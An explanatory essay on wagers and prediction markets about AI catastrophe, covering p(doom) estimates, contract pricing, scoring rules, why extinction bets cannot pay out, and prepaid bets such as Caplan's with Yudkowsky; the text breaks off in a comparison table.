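# Betting on AI catastrophe before it happens

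## What a bet on catastrophe is meant to reveal

A bet on AI catastrophe is a wager on whether artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, kill all of it, or do comparable damage. Some bettors might want profit or insurance, but the people who propose these bets mostly want information. They hope that the odds at which someone will stake money reveal what that person believes. The proposals range from private wagers between two people to contracts on public exchanges, and they all start from the fact that informed people disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is.

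### How far apart the estimates are

AI researchers call a person's estimate of the probability of doom their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a p(doom) of under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

Most of the well-known numbers lie in between. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found the field, said 10–20% in August 2026, and added that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly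 of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not involve extinction.

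People still give very different probabilities when they are asked nearly the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. That audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap.

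Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their answers agreed far more closely. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce what humans have written, including published polls. If so, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

People who give a p(doom) estimate lose nothing if it is wrong. A bookmaker who misprices a race loses money that afternoon, and an insurer who misjudges floods loses money when the claims arrive. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* draws this contrast and points out that averaging many estimates does not help, because nobody loses anything if the average is wrong either. Shendruk (2026) more bluntly calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

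Other rewards are on offer in the meantime. A high number can win attention, and a low one can reassure customers or investors. Hubinger made his statement weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many readers took it for fear marketing, while others took it for a blunder. Nobody outside can tell from the number alone whether its author was reporting a belief or serving some other purpose. (People do sometimes pay for their beliefs in other ways. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger. But a resignation does not come with a probability attached.)

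*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related complaint about the theories behind the high numbers. It argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make claims about future superintelligent systems that yield no testable predictions about earlier ones. Under a repost of the essay, one reader replied that a logical argument about a future system is not worthless just because nobody can test it yet. Another offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for advanced AI, or against what such timelines supposedly imply.

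### How a bet turns a belief into a price

The simplest tradable bet is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A prediction market is a market for these contracts. Exchanges under US federal regulation listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

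Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a stated AI disaster happens before 2031, and the contract trades at 20 cents. One trader buys "Yes" for 20 cents. Another sells "Yes", which is equivalent to buying "No" for 80 cents. Together they put up $1, which goes to the "Yes" buyer if the disaster happens before the deadline and to the "No" buyer otherwise. The "Yes" buyer therefore stands to gain 80 cents or lose 20, and the "No" buyer stands to gain 20 cents or lose 80.

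Which side a person takes depends on the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is p, a "Yes" contract is worth p × $1 to them on average, and they pay 20 cents for it:

expected gain from buying "Yes" = p × $1 − $0.20

Suppose a "Yes" contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% expects to make 30 cents on each contract, so they buy "Yes". Someone who thinks it is 5% would expect to lose 15 cents on "Yes", so they buy "No" and expect to make 15 cents. They trade because each expects to profit at the other's expense. Only someone who thinks the probability is exactly 20% has no reason to take either side.

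When news makes the disaster look more likely, more traders want to buy "Yes" at 20 cents than will sell it. Buyers raise their offers, and the price climbs until the money on the two sides balances again. Observers therefore read a price of 20 cents as a market estimate of 20%. The Congressional Research Service says this reading requires a liquid market, in which enough people trade that one order doesn't shift the price much.

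For the price to reflect the probability traders assign to the event, they must also value a dollar about equally whether or not it happens, not mind much that their money sits idle until the bet is settled, and trade on their beliefs. A hospital chain that the disaster would ruin might pay 20 cents for "Yes" while thinking the disaster has a 12% chance, for the same reason that householders pay more for fire insurance than their average loss. Financiers call this hedging, and enough of it pushes the price above the probability that anyone believes.

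A few terms come up with every such bet:

- Settlement is the decision that the event did or did not happen, and the payment that follows. Forecasting sites call it resolution. It needs a written rule that fixes what counts, by what date, and who decides.
- The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the bet, who owes the money if you win.
- Collateral is money or property that a bettor hands over at the start, so that the winner need not trust the loser to pay. In the example the 20 cents and the 80 cents are the collateral, and together they cover the whole payout. Two friends who shake hands on a bet have none, and each relies on the other's honesty and bank balance.

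Settlement does not show who had the right probability. If 2031 arrives without a disaster, the "No" side collects, but a buyer who put the chance at 30% has not been proved wrong, since they also thought a disaster was unlikely. Over hundreds of bets, a trader with bad probabilities will lose money to traders with better ones, but a single catastrophe does not provide that many bets. An observer therefore learns mostly from the trade itself, which shows that someone who expected to face settlement was willing to deal at 20 cents. If traders did not expect settlement, the price would be no more informative than an opinion with no money behind it.

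### Scoring a single forecaster

A trade shows only roughly what one person believes. Someone who buys a $1 contract at 20 cents for the expected profit thinks the event is more than 20% likely, but their estimate could be 21% or 99%. A questioner can get a forecaster's exact estimate with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe.

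The best-known example is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It takes the forecast f, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 20% and will receive $1 minus the score. Here is what three possible reports lead that forecaster to expect:

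| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 | 81.75 cents |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 84 cents |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75 cents |

The expected score weights the first outcome by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, because those are the probabilities the forecaster assigns to them. The forecaster does best by reporting honestly, and the expected penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the distance from the honest number. A report 15 points off costs 0.15², or 2.25 cents, and one 30 points off costs 9 cents. The squaring matters because if the questioner charged for the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by reporting zero.

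Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews the theory and concludes that bets and proper scoring rules are better than the alternatives when the questioner can eventually check the truth, because a forecaster's best report does not depend on what others report. The result assumes that forecasters are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout. It holds even if the questioner will probably never check, as long as there is some chance of a check and that chance does not depend on the outcome. Lehmann also gives a reason to pay forecasters. Working out what one believes takes effort, and a respondent who gets the same reward for any answer has no financial reason to make that effort.

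### Extinction and partial catastrophe

The discussion so far has assumed that people can look back on the event. Whether they could look back on an AI catastrophe depends on which catastrophe the bettors have in mind.

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, after which nobody can pay a bet or benefit from winning one. A partial catastrophe is a very large loss of life or wealth that leaves people, courts and money in place, so the loser can still pay. Partial catastrophe is a wide category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophic outcome as something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual.

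The same people give very different probabilities depending on the threshold for catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The median expert put the chance of that by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100.

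Both of those events are partial catastrophes. Most of humanity would survive even the larger one, though courts and banks might not still work after 800 million deaths. A single bad cyberattack or power grid failure could cause the smaller one, and the forecasters named these kinds of causes most often. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that the smaller event will happen and still think extinction is almost impossible.

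Permanent disempowerment, the other outcome in the 2023 survey question, fits neither category well. If humans survive but no longer control their institutions, whether a bettor can collect depends on who or what runs the courts and the currency. The survey's 5% is a single probability for extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be used directly as the odds for a bet on either one alone.

### Three tests for any design

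The first test is whether the winner can collect the money and use it. The winner must survive, a counterparty or pool of collateral must still exist, someone must have the authority to settle the contract, and money must still buy things. Extinction removes all of these conditions, and lesser disasters may remove some. A payment that arrives just before the end is worth only what the winner can do with it in the time left.

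The price of a bet on catastrophe should rise and fall with how likely traders think the catastrophe is, and with nothing else. Real prices also respond to interest rates, demand for insurance and doubts about how a judge will read the settlement rule. When a bet on the catastrophe itself could not be paid out, bettors can use a proxy contract, which pays out on an event they think is related. They then take on basis risk, meaning that the proxy may pay when the real loss has not occurred, or fail to pay when it has. If the price of a proxy doubles, an observer has to work out whether traders have changed their minds about the catastrophe or only about the proxy.

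The last test is whether people may lawfully trade the contract. If they may not, it will not produce a public price, however well designed it is. In the United States, the main regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Commodity Exchange Act's Special Rule lets it bar event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Several ways AI might kill a great many people would fall into one of these categories.

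## Why a bet on extinction cannot pay the winner

The trader in the earlier example valued a "Yes" contract at p × $1, assuming that the contract would pay out if the disaster happened and that the winner would then value the dollar as much as a dollar today. Neither assumption is safe when the disaster may kill the winner, the loser or both.

### What a buyer will pay

Take a trader who believes the catastrophe has probability p. If it happens, they collect only if someone can still pay, so p must shrink by a factor s, the chance of payment once the catastrophe has happened. The dollar may then matter more or less to them than a dollar does now. The factor v measures this: it is 1 if they value the two equally, 3 if they need the later dollar three times as badly, and 0 if they can do nothing with it. They must also wait T years, during which the same money could have earned interest at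 a yearly rate r, so $1 due in T years is worth only 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. The most the trader will pay for the contract is therefore:

q = p × s × v / (1 + r)^T

Extinction makes both s and v zero, and either alone makes q zero for every value of p. LeCun, who puts p at 0.01%, and Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%, would therefore both bid nothing for the contract. Shendruk quotes Evan Hubinger as writing that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but he has no more reason to buy the contract than a colleague who finds the idea absurd. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised the problem with v by asking what anyone could hand over in such a world that would be worth as much as $50 is now.

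A partial catastrophe leaves something to price. Keep Hubinger's figures of 10% and a decade, but suppose the disaster leaves an even chance that the exchange can pay. With v at 1 and interest at 4%:

q = 0.10 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.04^10 = 0.05 / 1.48 ≈ $0.034

The trader thinks the catastrophe has a 10% chance and will pay 3.4 cents. If they expect the disaster to leave them poor, and so set v at 3, they will pay 10.1 cents. That looks like an accurate report of a 10% belief, but only because the errors happen to cancel. Traders with quite different beliefs arrive at the same price:

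| Believed probability (p) | Chance of payment (s) | Worth of a dollar (v) | Price for a payment in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3 | 10.1 cents |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 10.1 cents |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 10.1 cents |
| 60% | 0.25 | 1 | 10.1 cents |

Anyone can look up the interest rate and the deadline, but s and v are each trader's private guesses about a world nobody has seen. An observer who doesn't know those guesses can't calculate p from the price. Even though this contract can pay, a price of 10 cents is equally consistent with a p of 10% and a p of 60%.

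### The survivor's record

Some forecasting sites reward forecasters with points or reputation, but a correct forecast of extinction can't earn those either. Every extinction question that has settled has settled "no", and every later one will too, because nobody would be left to record a "yes".

Suppose the true risk of extinction were 10% a year for ten years, which would give humanity a 35% chance of surviving the decade. If humanity survived, a forecaster who had said 0% every year would have ten perfect scores, just as if there had been no danger, while one who had correctly said 10% would have ten slightly worse scores. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare them.

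The Brier score shows what this does to a forecaster who cares only about the score. Someone who believes p and reports f normally expects a penalty of

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

which is smallest when f equals p. The first term is the penalty for having said too little when the event happens. Extinction removes it, since nobody remains to impose the penalty or suffer it. That leaves (1 − p) × f², which is smallest at f = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting zero whatever they believe. Lehmann's result that scoring works even when checks are rare required that the chance of a check not depend on the outcome, and here the outcome decides it completely.

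A partial catastrophe shrinks the first term but doesn't reduce it to zero. If s is 0.5 and v is 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 5.3%.

### Extinction questions on Manifold and Metaculus

Traders on Manifold mostly bet with mana, a play currency that they cannot cash out. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* settles "no" if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Its creator, who posts as jack, has said that prediction markets' reward for accuracy, usually their strength, "turn[s] into a negative" on such questions. Jack did find one way for "Yes" traders to collect. Because the rule counts only biological humans, they would win if everyone had copied their mind into a computer and Manifold still existed.

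*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a series of pseudonymous posts, compares Manifold's extinction prices to opinion polls, because "Yes" holders would be dead before they could collect any mana and "No" holders can earn more elsewhere while they wait. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gives more weight to the first problem and concludes that traders have an incentive to bet "No", since that at least gives them a chance of profit.

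Traders have no incentive at all on some questions, because nobody could collect on the right answer. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists several that he created, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. The leading answer was that AI would gradually monopolise resources, and an engineered pandemic came second. A reader called such markets "mana-weighted polls". Another user has opened a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would settle the relevant markets correctly.

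Metaculus, the other large site, has no betting. Forecasters there earn scores, a track record and medals. A commenter speaking for the site on Astral Codex Ten said that it encourages people to enter their true beliefs on questions where the prospect of extinction biases the incentives. Many forecasters may well do so out of conscience, but the scoring system does not enforce it.

The main Metaculus question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), stood at 1% in November 2025. Two narrower ones stood at 2% a month earlier: *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work. The same pages list forecasts on related questions:

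| Event | Forecast, late 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction before 2100, from any cause | 1% | about 1,700 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 |
| Extinction five years after AGI | 2% | 142 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, before 2100 | 35% | 413 |
| Extinction within 20 years, if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 | 22% | 44 |

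The forecasters who expect a one-in-three chance of a huge loss of life, and can hope to see that question settled, put extinction at 1% or 2%. Most of that gap is probably sincere, since killing everyone is far harder than killing a tenth. But some of the numbers have been hard to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* records an earlier moment when the main extinction question stood at 0.3% while a set of Metaculus questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% before 2100. For both to be right, only about one such collapse in 40 could end in extinction. The 22% in the table, for a fall of about the same size, amounts to more than one in five. (Metaculus also publishes its own weighted forecast, which implied a 3.7% chance of the collapse and so a smaller conflict.)

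Jack tried a similar check by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of weak AGI to extinction after a collapse. The result was a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade, while Metaculus's direct forecast was then 1.4% for the whole century. Jack admitted that the five forecasts fit together only loosely, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

*Is it so much to ask* reports that some people have joked about betting low on the more existential questions, but that is thin evidence that forecasters shade their answers for points. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* thinks even slight concern for accuracy should outweigh that motive for 2100, because by then the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or the site gone, or the points worthless to them. That seems right for a question closing in 2100, but less so for one closing in 2030 or 2036, when today's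 forecasters expect to be around to enjoy their ranking. And if the points do not matter, the forecast is an opinion with no penalty for error, like the p(doom) figures that betting was supposed to improve on.

One Manifold user created a market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, on how likely people in 2023 should have thought an AI catastrophe was. It stood at 38%. The creator plans to settle it by polling philosophers, AI professionals, superintelligences and other experts, though the first commenter raised the possibility that the creator will be dead by 2100. The poll could credit a forecaster who saw a real danger that humanity escaped, which an ordinary "no" resolution cannot do. But the poll can only take place if humanity survives, and the experts may then take survival as evidence that the danger was small.

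### Why near-impossible events trade above zero

Extinction pushes an honest price towards zero. Other forces push prices up, and they affect contracts on very unlikely events of every kind.

Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "Yes" reached 5 cents within three days and then traded at about 3 cents. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* explains why sceptics did not push the price to zero. To win over $13,000, they would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year. Their return would have been about 1%, and US government bonds paid far more.

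Under the pricing formula, a trader who is certain that an event will not happen values "No" at 1/(1 + r)^T dollars. At 4% interest, that is 96.2 cents for a one-year contract. The two sides must put up $1 between them, so "Yes" has to sell for at least 3.8 cents for this trader to match the return on a bond. On a ten-year contract, the trader will pay at most 67.6 cents, and someone would have to put up the other 32.4 cents for a "Yes" that may be worthless. If the event is extinction, nobody buying for the payout will put up any money for "Yes", so the two sides will not trade.

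Traders staked about $3.3 million on the 2025 contract, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). The 5.5% gain went to those who bought "No" at the spring peak, according to Parry's *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (2026). Polymarket listed the contract again for 2026, and by December its trading volume had passed $70 million, with "Yes" between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year. The price of "Yes" roughly doubled in February. Parry cites a report that blamed a second Polymarket contract, on whether the first would trade above 5%, because holders of "Yes" in the second could profit by pushing up the price of the first.

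Some "Yes" buyers may have been betting that the contract would be settled wrongly. According to the post on the 2025 contract, the chance of such an error was very unlikely to be worth 3 cents, but a reader replied that Polymarket had settled a contract on a Ukrainian minerals deal as "yes" when no deal had happened. On an extinction contract, such an error is nearly the only way for "Yes" to pay, and it can happen only if people survive, so a buyer hoping for one should pay less as extinction becomes more likely.

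Readers of the post suggested that exchanges invest the stakes in government bonds and pay the interest to the winner. That would remove most of the effect of locked-up capital on prices. Unless exchanges pay interest, a price of 3 cents on extinction within a year might be no more informative than a price of 3 cents on the Second Coming.

People also bet on unlikely outcomes when the wait is short. Gamblers have long overpaid for outsiders and underpaid for likely winners, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked for this bias on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. They collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025, with every price taken within ten days of closing. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after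 fees, while buyers of those above 50 cents made a small profit.

A small error in probability produces a large loss at these prices. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyer loses 40% on average. The bias appeared even in the fifth of contracts with the highest volume, though it may have weakened in 2025. Traders who posted offers lost 9.6% on average and those who accepted them lost 31.5%. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities. The interest traders forgo while their money is tied up can explain little of the bias, since ten days' interest on a dollar is about a tenth of a cent.

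The evidence from Polymarket is much larger and less tidy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts, from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to settlement, leaving out fees. Their result for purchases below 10 cents depends on how they average:

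| Method of averaging | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Every event counts equally, with its related contracts grouped together | +4.1% |

The first figure is imprecise enough that the true return could be zero. Longshot returns tended to be worst in events with many separate contracts, such as an election with a long list of candidates. Grouping stops these events from dominating the average, so the sign changes in the last row. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sport. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that experienced accounts lost money, and that the losses were no smaller where traders could share collateral across related contracts.

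An observer therefore cannot apply a correction from Kalshi or Polymarket to a catastrophe contract. Both studies compare prices with how often contracts won, and no one can ever record a win for an extinction contract.

Even without bias, a low price is consistent with a range of average beliefs. Bürgi and colleagues describe a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski, in which traders value a gamble at its average payout and stake all their wealth on their preferred side. At a price of q, their average belief can lie anywhere between q² and 2q − q². For a 3-cent contract, the range is 0.09% to 5.9%. In later models the price matches the average belief, but only under particular assumptions about how traders size their bets and how their beliefs spread around the average.

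### Selling before the end

Traders can sell a contract before it settles. Someone who fears extinction could buy "Yes" at 3 cents, sell at 10 cents after a frightening incident alarms other traders, and spend the profit before any extinction happens. If traders can do this, the price might rise and fall with the danger even though the contract never pays.

Traders have made money this way on events that almost nobody expected. In late October 2024, Polymarket contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky traded at around 0.3 cents. On election day they reached about 1.5 cents because people holding "No" needed cash for other bets, and anyone who had bought in October could sell for five times the price. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* proposes that buyers of the Jesus contract were hoping for a similar price rise. One reader noted that people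 would probably stop using money if Jesus did return, in which case these buyers also needed to sell beforehand to profit.

Figures for the 2026 contract fit this account. On 12 June, CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* showed $63.7 million in total trading but only $1.83 million in open interest, the value of the contracts still outstanding. Most of the money had evidently left the market. Traders hoping to resell would produce that pattern, but so would the rewards Polymarket pays to traders who keep offers open on both sides of a market.

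It is hard to find a final buyer for an extinction contract. Whoever buys "Yes" on the last day of trading must hold it to settlement, when either humanity has survived and the contract pays nothing, or the buyer is dead. A buyer who understands this offers nothing. Someone thinking of buying a day earlier can foresee that, so they offer nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. An alarming incident raises the probability of extinction but not the price, because the payout is still worth nothing to a dead buyer.

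A speculator can still profit by selling to someone who has not followed this reasoning. One reader of the Jesus post compared the trade to a game of hot potato, in which "Yes" holders profit as long as others keep trading and the last holders are stuck with their shares. A price sustained this way depends on how much foresight traders expect of each other.

A trader who already holds "No" is the one buyer who can pay for "Yes" without making a mistake. On Polymarket a "Yes" and a "No" cancel out, and the exchange releases the dollar at once. Suppose a "No" holder in a one-year extinction contract comes to believe that the risk is 30%. Their "No" is now worth 0.7 / 1.04, or 67.3 cents, to them. They would pay up to 32.7 cents for a "Yes" to get the dollar while they can still spend it, so this buyer is responding to the danger.

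But it is cheaper for them to sell the "No" to someone who is still calm, since a trader who sees no risk will pay up to 96.2 cents for it. As long as calm traders have spare cash, nobody needs to pay more than 3.8 cents for "Yes", however frightened the rest of the market is. If the calm traders run out of money, the price of "Yes" can rise, but it could settle almost anywhere below 32.7 cents, because a "Yes" holder who has no other way to get paid would accept a single cent.

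Profiting from resale also depends on getting a warning early enough. If a catastrophe unfolds over years of worsening incidents, a speculator has time to sell and enjoy the money. A sudden catastrophe leaves no time for either, so people who expect one would not buy for resale.

Resale works much better when the last buyer has some chance of collecting. In the partial catastrophe priced earlier, news that raised everyone's estimate from 10% to 30% would raise the contract's price from 3.4 cents to 10.1 cents, and an early buyer could triple their money by selling to someone willing to hold it. In a bet on extinction, the believer needs the money before the event. The simplest source is the doubter, who can pay at the start and be repaid if the world survives.

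## Bets the doubter pays in advance, and other long-dated wagers

In a prepaid bet, the doubter pays the believer up front, and the believer repays a larger sum if the world survives. If the world ends, the believer has already had the use of the money.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

The best-known prepaid bet began in January 2017, when the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If non-aligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

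Yudkowsky wrote the terms and Caplan published them. Most concern what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Under the terms, he also wins if someone who controls an AI uses it to end the world on purpose, but not if someone merely builds an AI and releases it. Neither man may argue that the world's apparent survival is a simulation or an AI's deception. If Caplan dies, his heirs collect, but Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

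Caplan said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect his winnings whatever the cause. The careful definition of "non-aligned" therefore makes no financial difference to him.

The $100 doubles in just under 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below that figure. If they rose above it, he could double his money elsewhere.

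### The break-even belief

Suppose the doubter pays X now and the believer will owe Y in T years, with both sums in today's prices. A believer who was sure of surviving would discount the future payment at some real yearly rate r, as in the earlier pricing formula, and so would treat it as a cost of Y/(1 + r)^T today. But they expect to make the payment only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p. They break even when the money they receive equals the expected cost:

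X = (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^T

Solving for p gives the break-even belief:

p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y

On this reckoning, anyone whose p is higher gains on average by taking the money, and anyone whose p is lower gains by paying it. For the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, X is $100, Y is $200 and T is about 13 years:

| Real interest rate (r) | Break-even belief |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
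| 5.5% | about 0% |

Inferring Yudkowsky's estimate of doom from the bet requires knowing r, the rate at which he would swap money now for money later, and nobody else knows it. A rate of 2% would imply that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%, but a sufficiently impatient person would accept the same terms while thinking AI harmless.

The formula also assumes that the believer spends the $100. Suppose Yudkowsky had put it in a savings account paying 2% above inflation. If the world survived, he would have $129 and owe $200, a loss of $71. If it ended, he would gain nothing, because he would lose the savings along with the debt. He could not profit from the bet, however likely he thought doom was.

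### The loan objection

The economist Scott Sumner raised the main objection in a comment under Caplan's announcement. He could not see how the bet differed from ordinary borrowing, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Suppose a bank will lend Yudkowsky $100 at 2% above inflation until 2030. He will owe the bank $129 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. Caplan's terms give him the same $100 today, and he will owe $200 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. The loan is $71 cheaper in the only case where he repays anyone, so he should take the loan whether he thinks doom has a 1% chance or a 99% chance. If the bank wanted 8%, he would owe it $272, and Caplan's offer would be better at every level of fear. With b as the real rate at which a person can borrow:

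expected saving from choosing the bet over the loan = (1 − p) × [X(1 + b)^T − Y]

Unless the person is certain of doom, the interest rates in the bracket alone determine whether the bet beats the loan, and the belief p affects only the size of the saving.

The same reasoning applies to the doubter. Caplan could have bought a government bond, which would also be worthless to him if the world ended. A saver who put the chance of doom at 40% but still wanted to save $100 until 2030 would have found Yudkowsky's 5.5% a year just as attractive as Caplan did, provided they trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

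The value of p should affect how much a person borrows in total and how fast they spend it. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. "Obviously" is too strong, because someone who puts doom at 50% has an even chance of surviving with the debts, banks limit what people can borrow, and a frightened person may want to spend money on something other than enjoyment. Still, Caplan's test is better than looking at the terms of any single bet, because a person's total borrowing and saving depend on how long they expect to live.

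### What accepting the bet reveals

The break-even formula becomes relevant again for someone who can't get a bank loan, since the bet may be their only way to bring future money forward. Their acceptance is then some evidence about p, but it also reflects their impatience. People who can't get a loan may be very short of cash, so an observer should be slow to interpret their acceptance as fear.

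Someone who takes the bet when they could borrow more cheaply is paying for something besides the money, probably publicity. In the 2% example, they pay an extra $71 in 2030. Sumner wrote that if two prominent intellectuals want to put their predictions on record in a way that people will notice, "then it's fine". The record can be useful because it commits both of them to a date and a definition of the end of the world, but it doesn't measure a probability. Another reader thought the sum too trivial to signal much.

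Yudkowsky warned against inferring his beliefs from the bet. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit Caplan's record by getting him to bet on the world's survival, and he wrote this motive into the terms. In the comments he said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", though he thought readers might learn something from the date he had chosen.

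One commenter described an older prepaid bet that no ordinary loan can copy. In 2008 the commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a non-aligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. If he had borrowed the $10 at 2% above inflation instead, he would owe about $15 after 20 years if the world survived, whether or not anyone had created one. Over that period, taking the bet is better than borrowing only for someone who thinks that, if the world survives, there is less than a 1.5% chance that someone will have created such an AI.

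That judgement does depend on how deadly the machine would be, so this bet avoids Sumner's objection. It has its own ambiguity, because a person could accept it believing either that superintelligence would kill everyone or that nobody will build one in time. The two sides would also have to agree on whether the AI in the surviving world was non-aligned.

### Two bets with Greg Colbourn

For seven years nobody made a larger bet of this kind in public. Then Vasco Grilo, a donor to effective-altruist causes who had come to doubt the value of work on extinction risk, looked for someone very worried about AI to bet with. He approached Greg Colbourn, who had told him that artificial general intelligence was 0–5 years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next ten years.

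In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes a bet in which he paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. Grilo can take the money himself or name an organisation to receive it, and he expects to choose The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

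In 2026 Colbourn made a smaller bet with Caplan, who paid him $250. Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. In all three bets the believer promises to repay double, so the odds look the same, but the time allowed for repayment makes the later two far more expensive:

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Time until repayment | Interest above inflation | Break-even belief at a 2% rate |
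|---|---|---|---|---|---|
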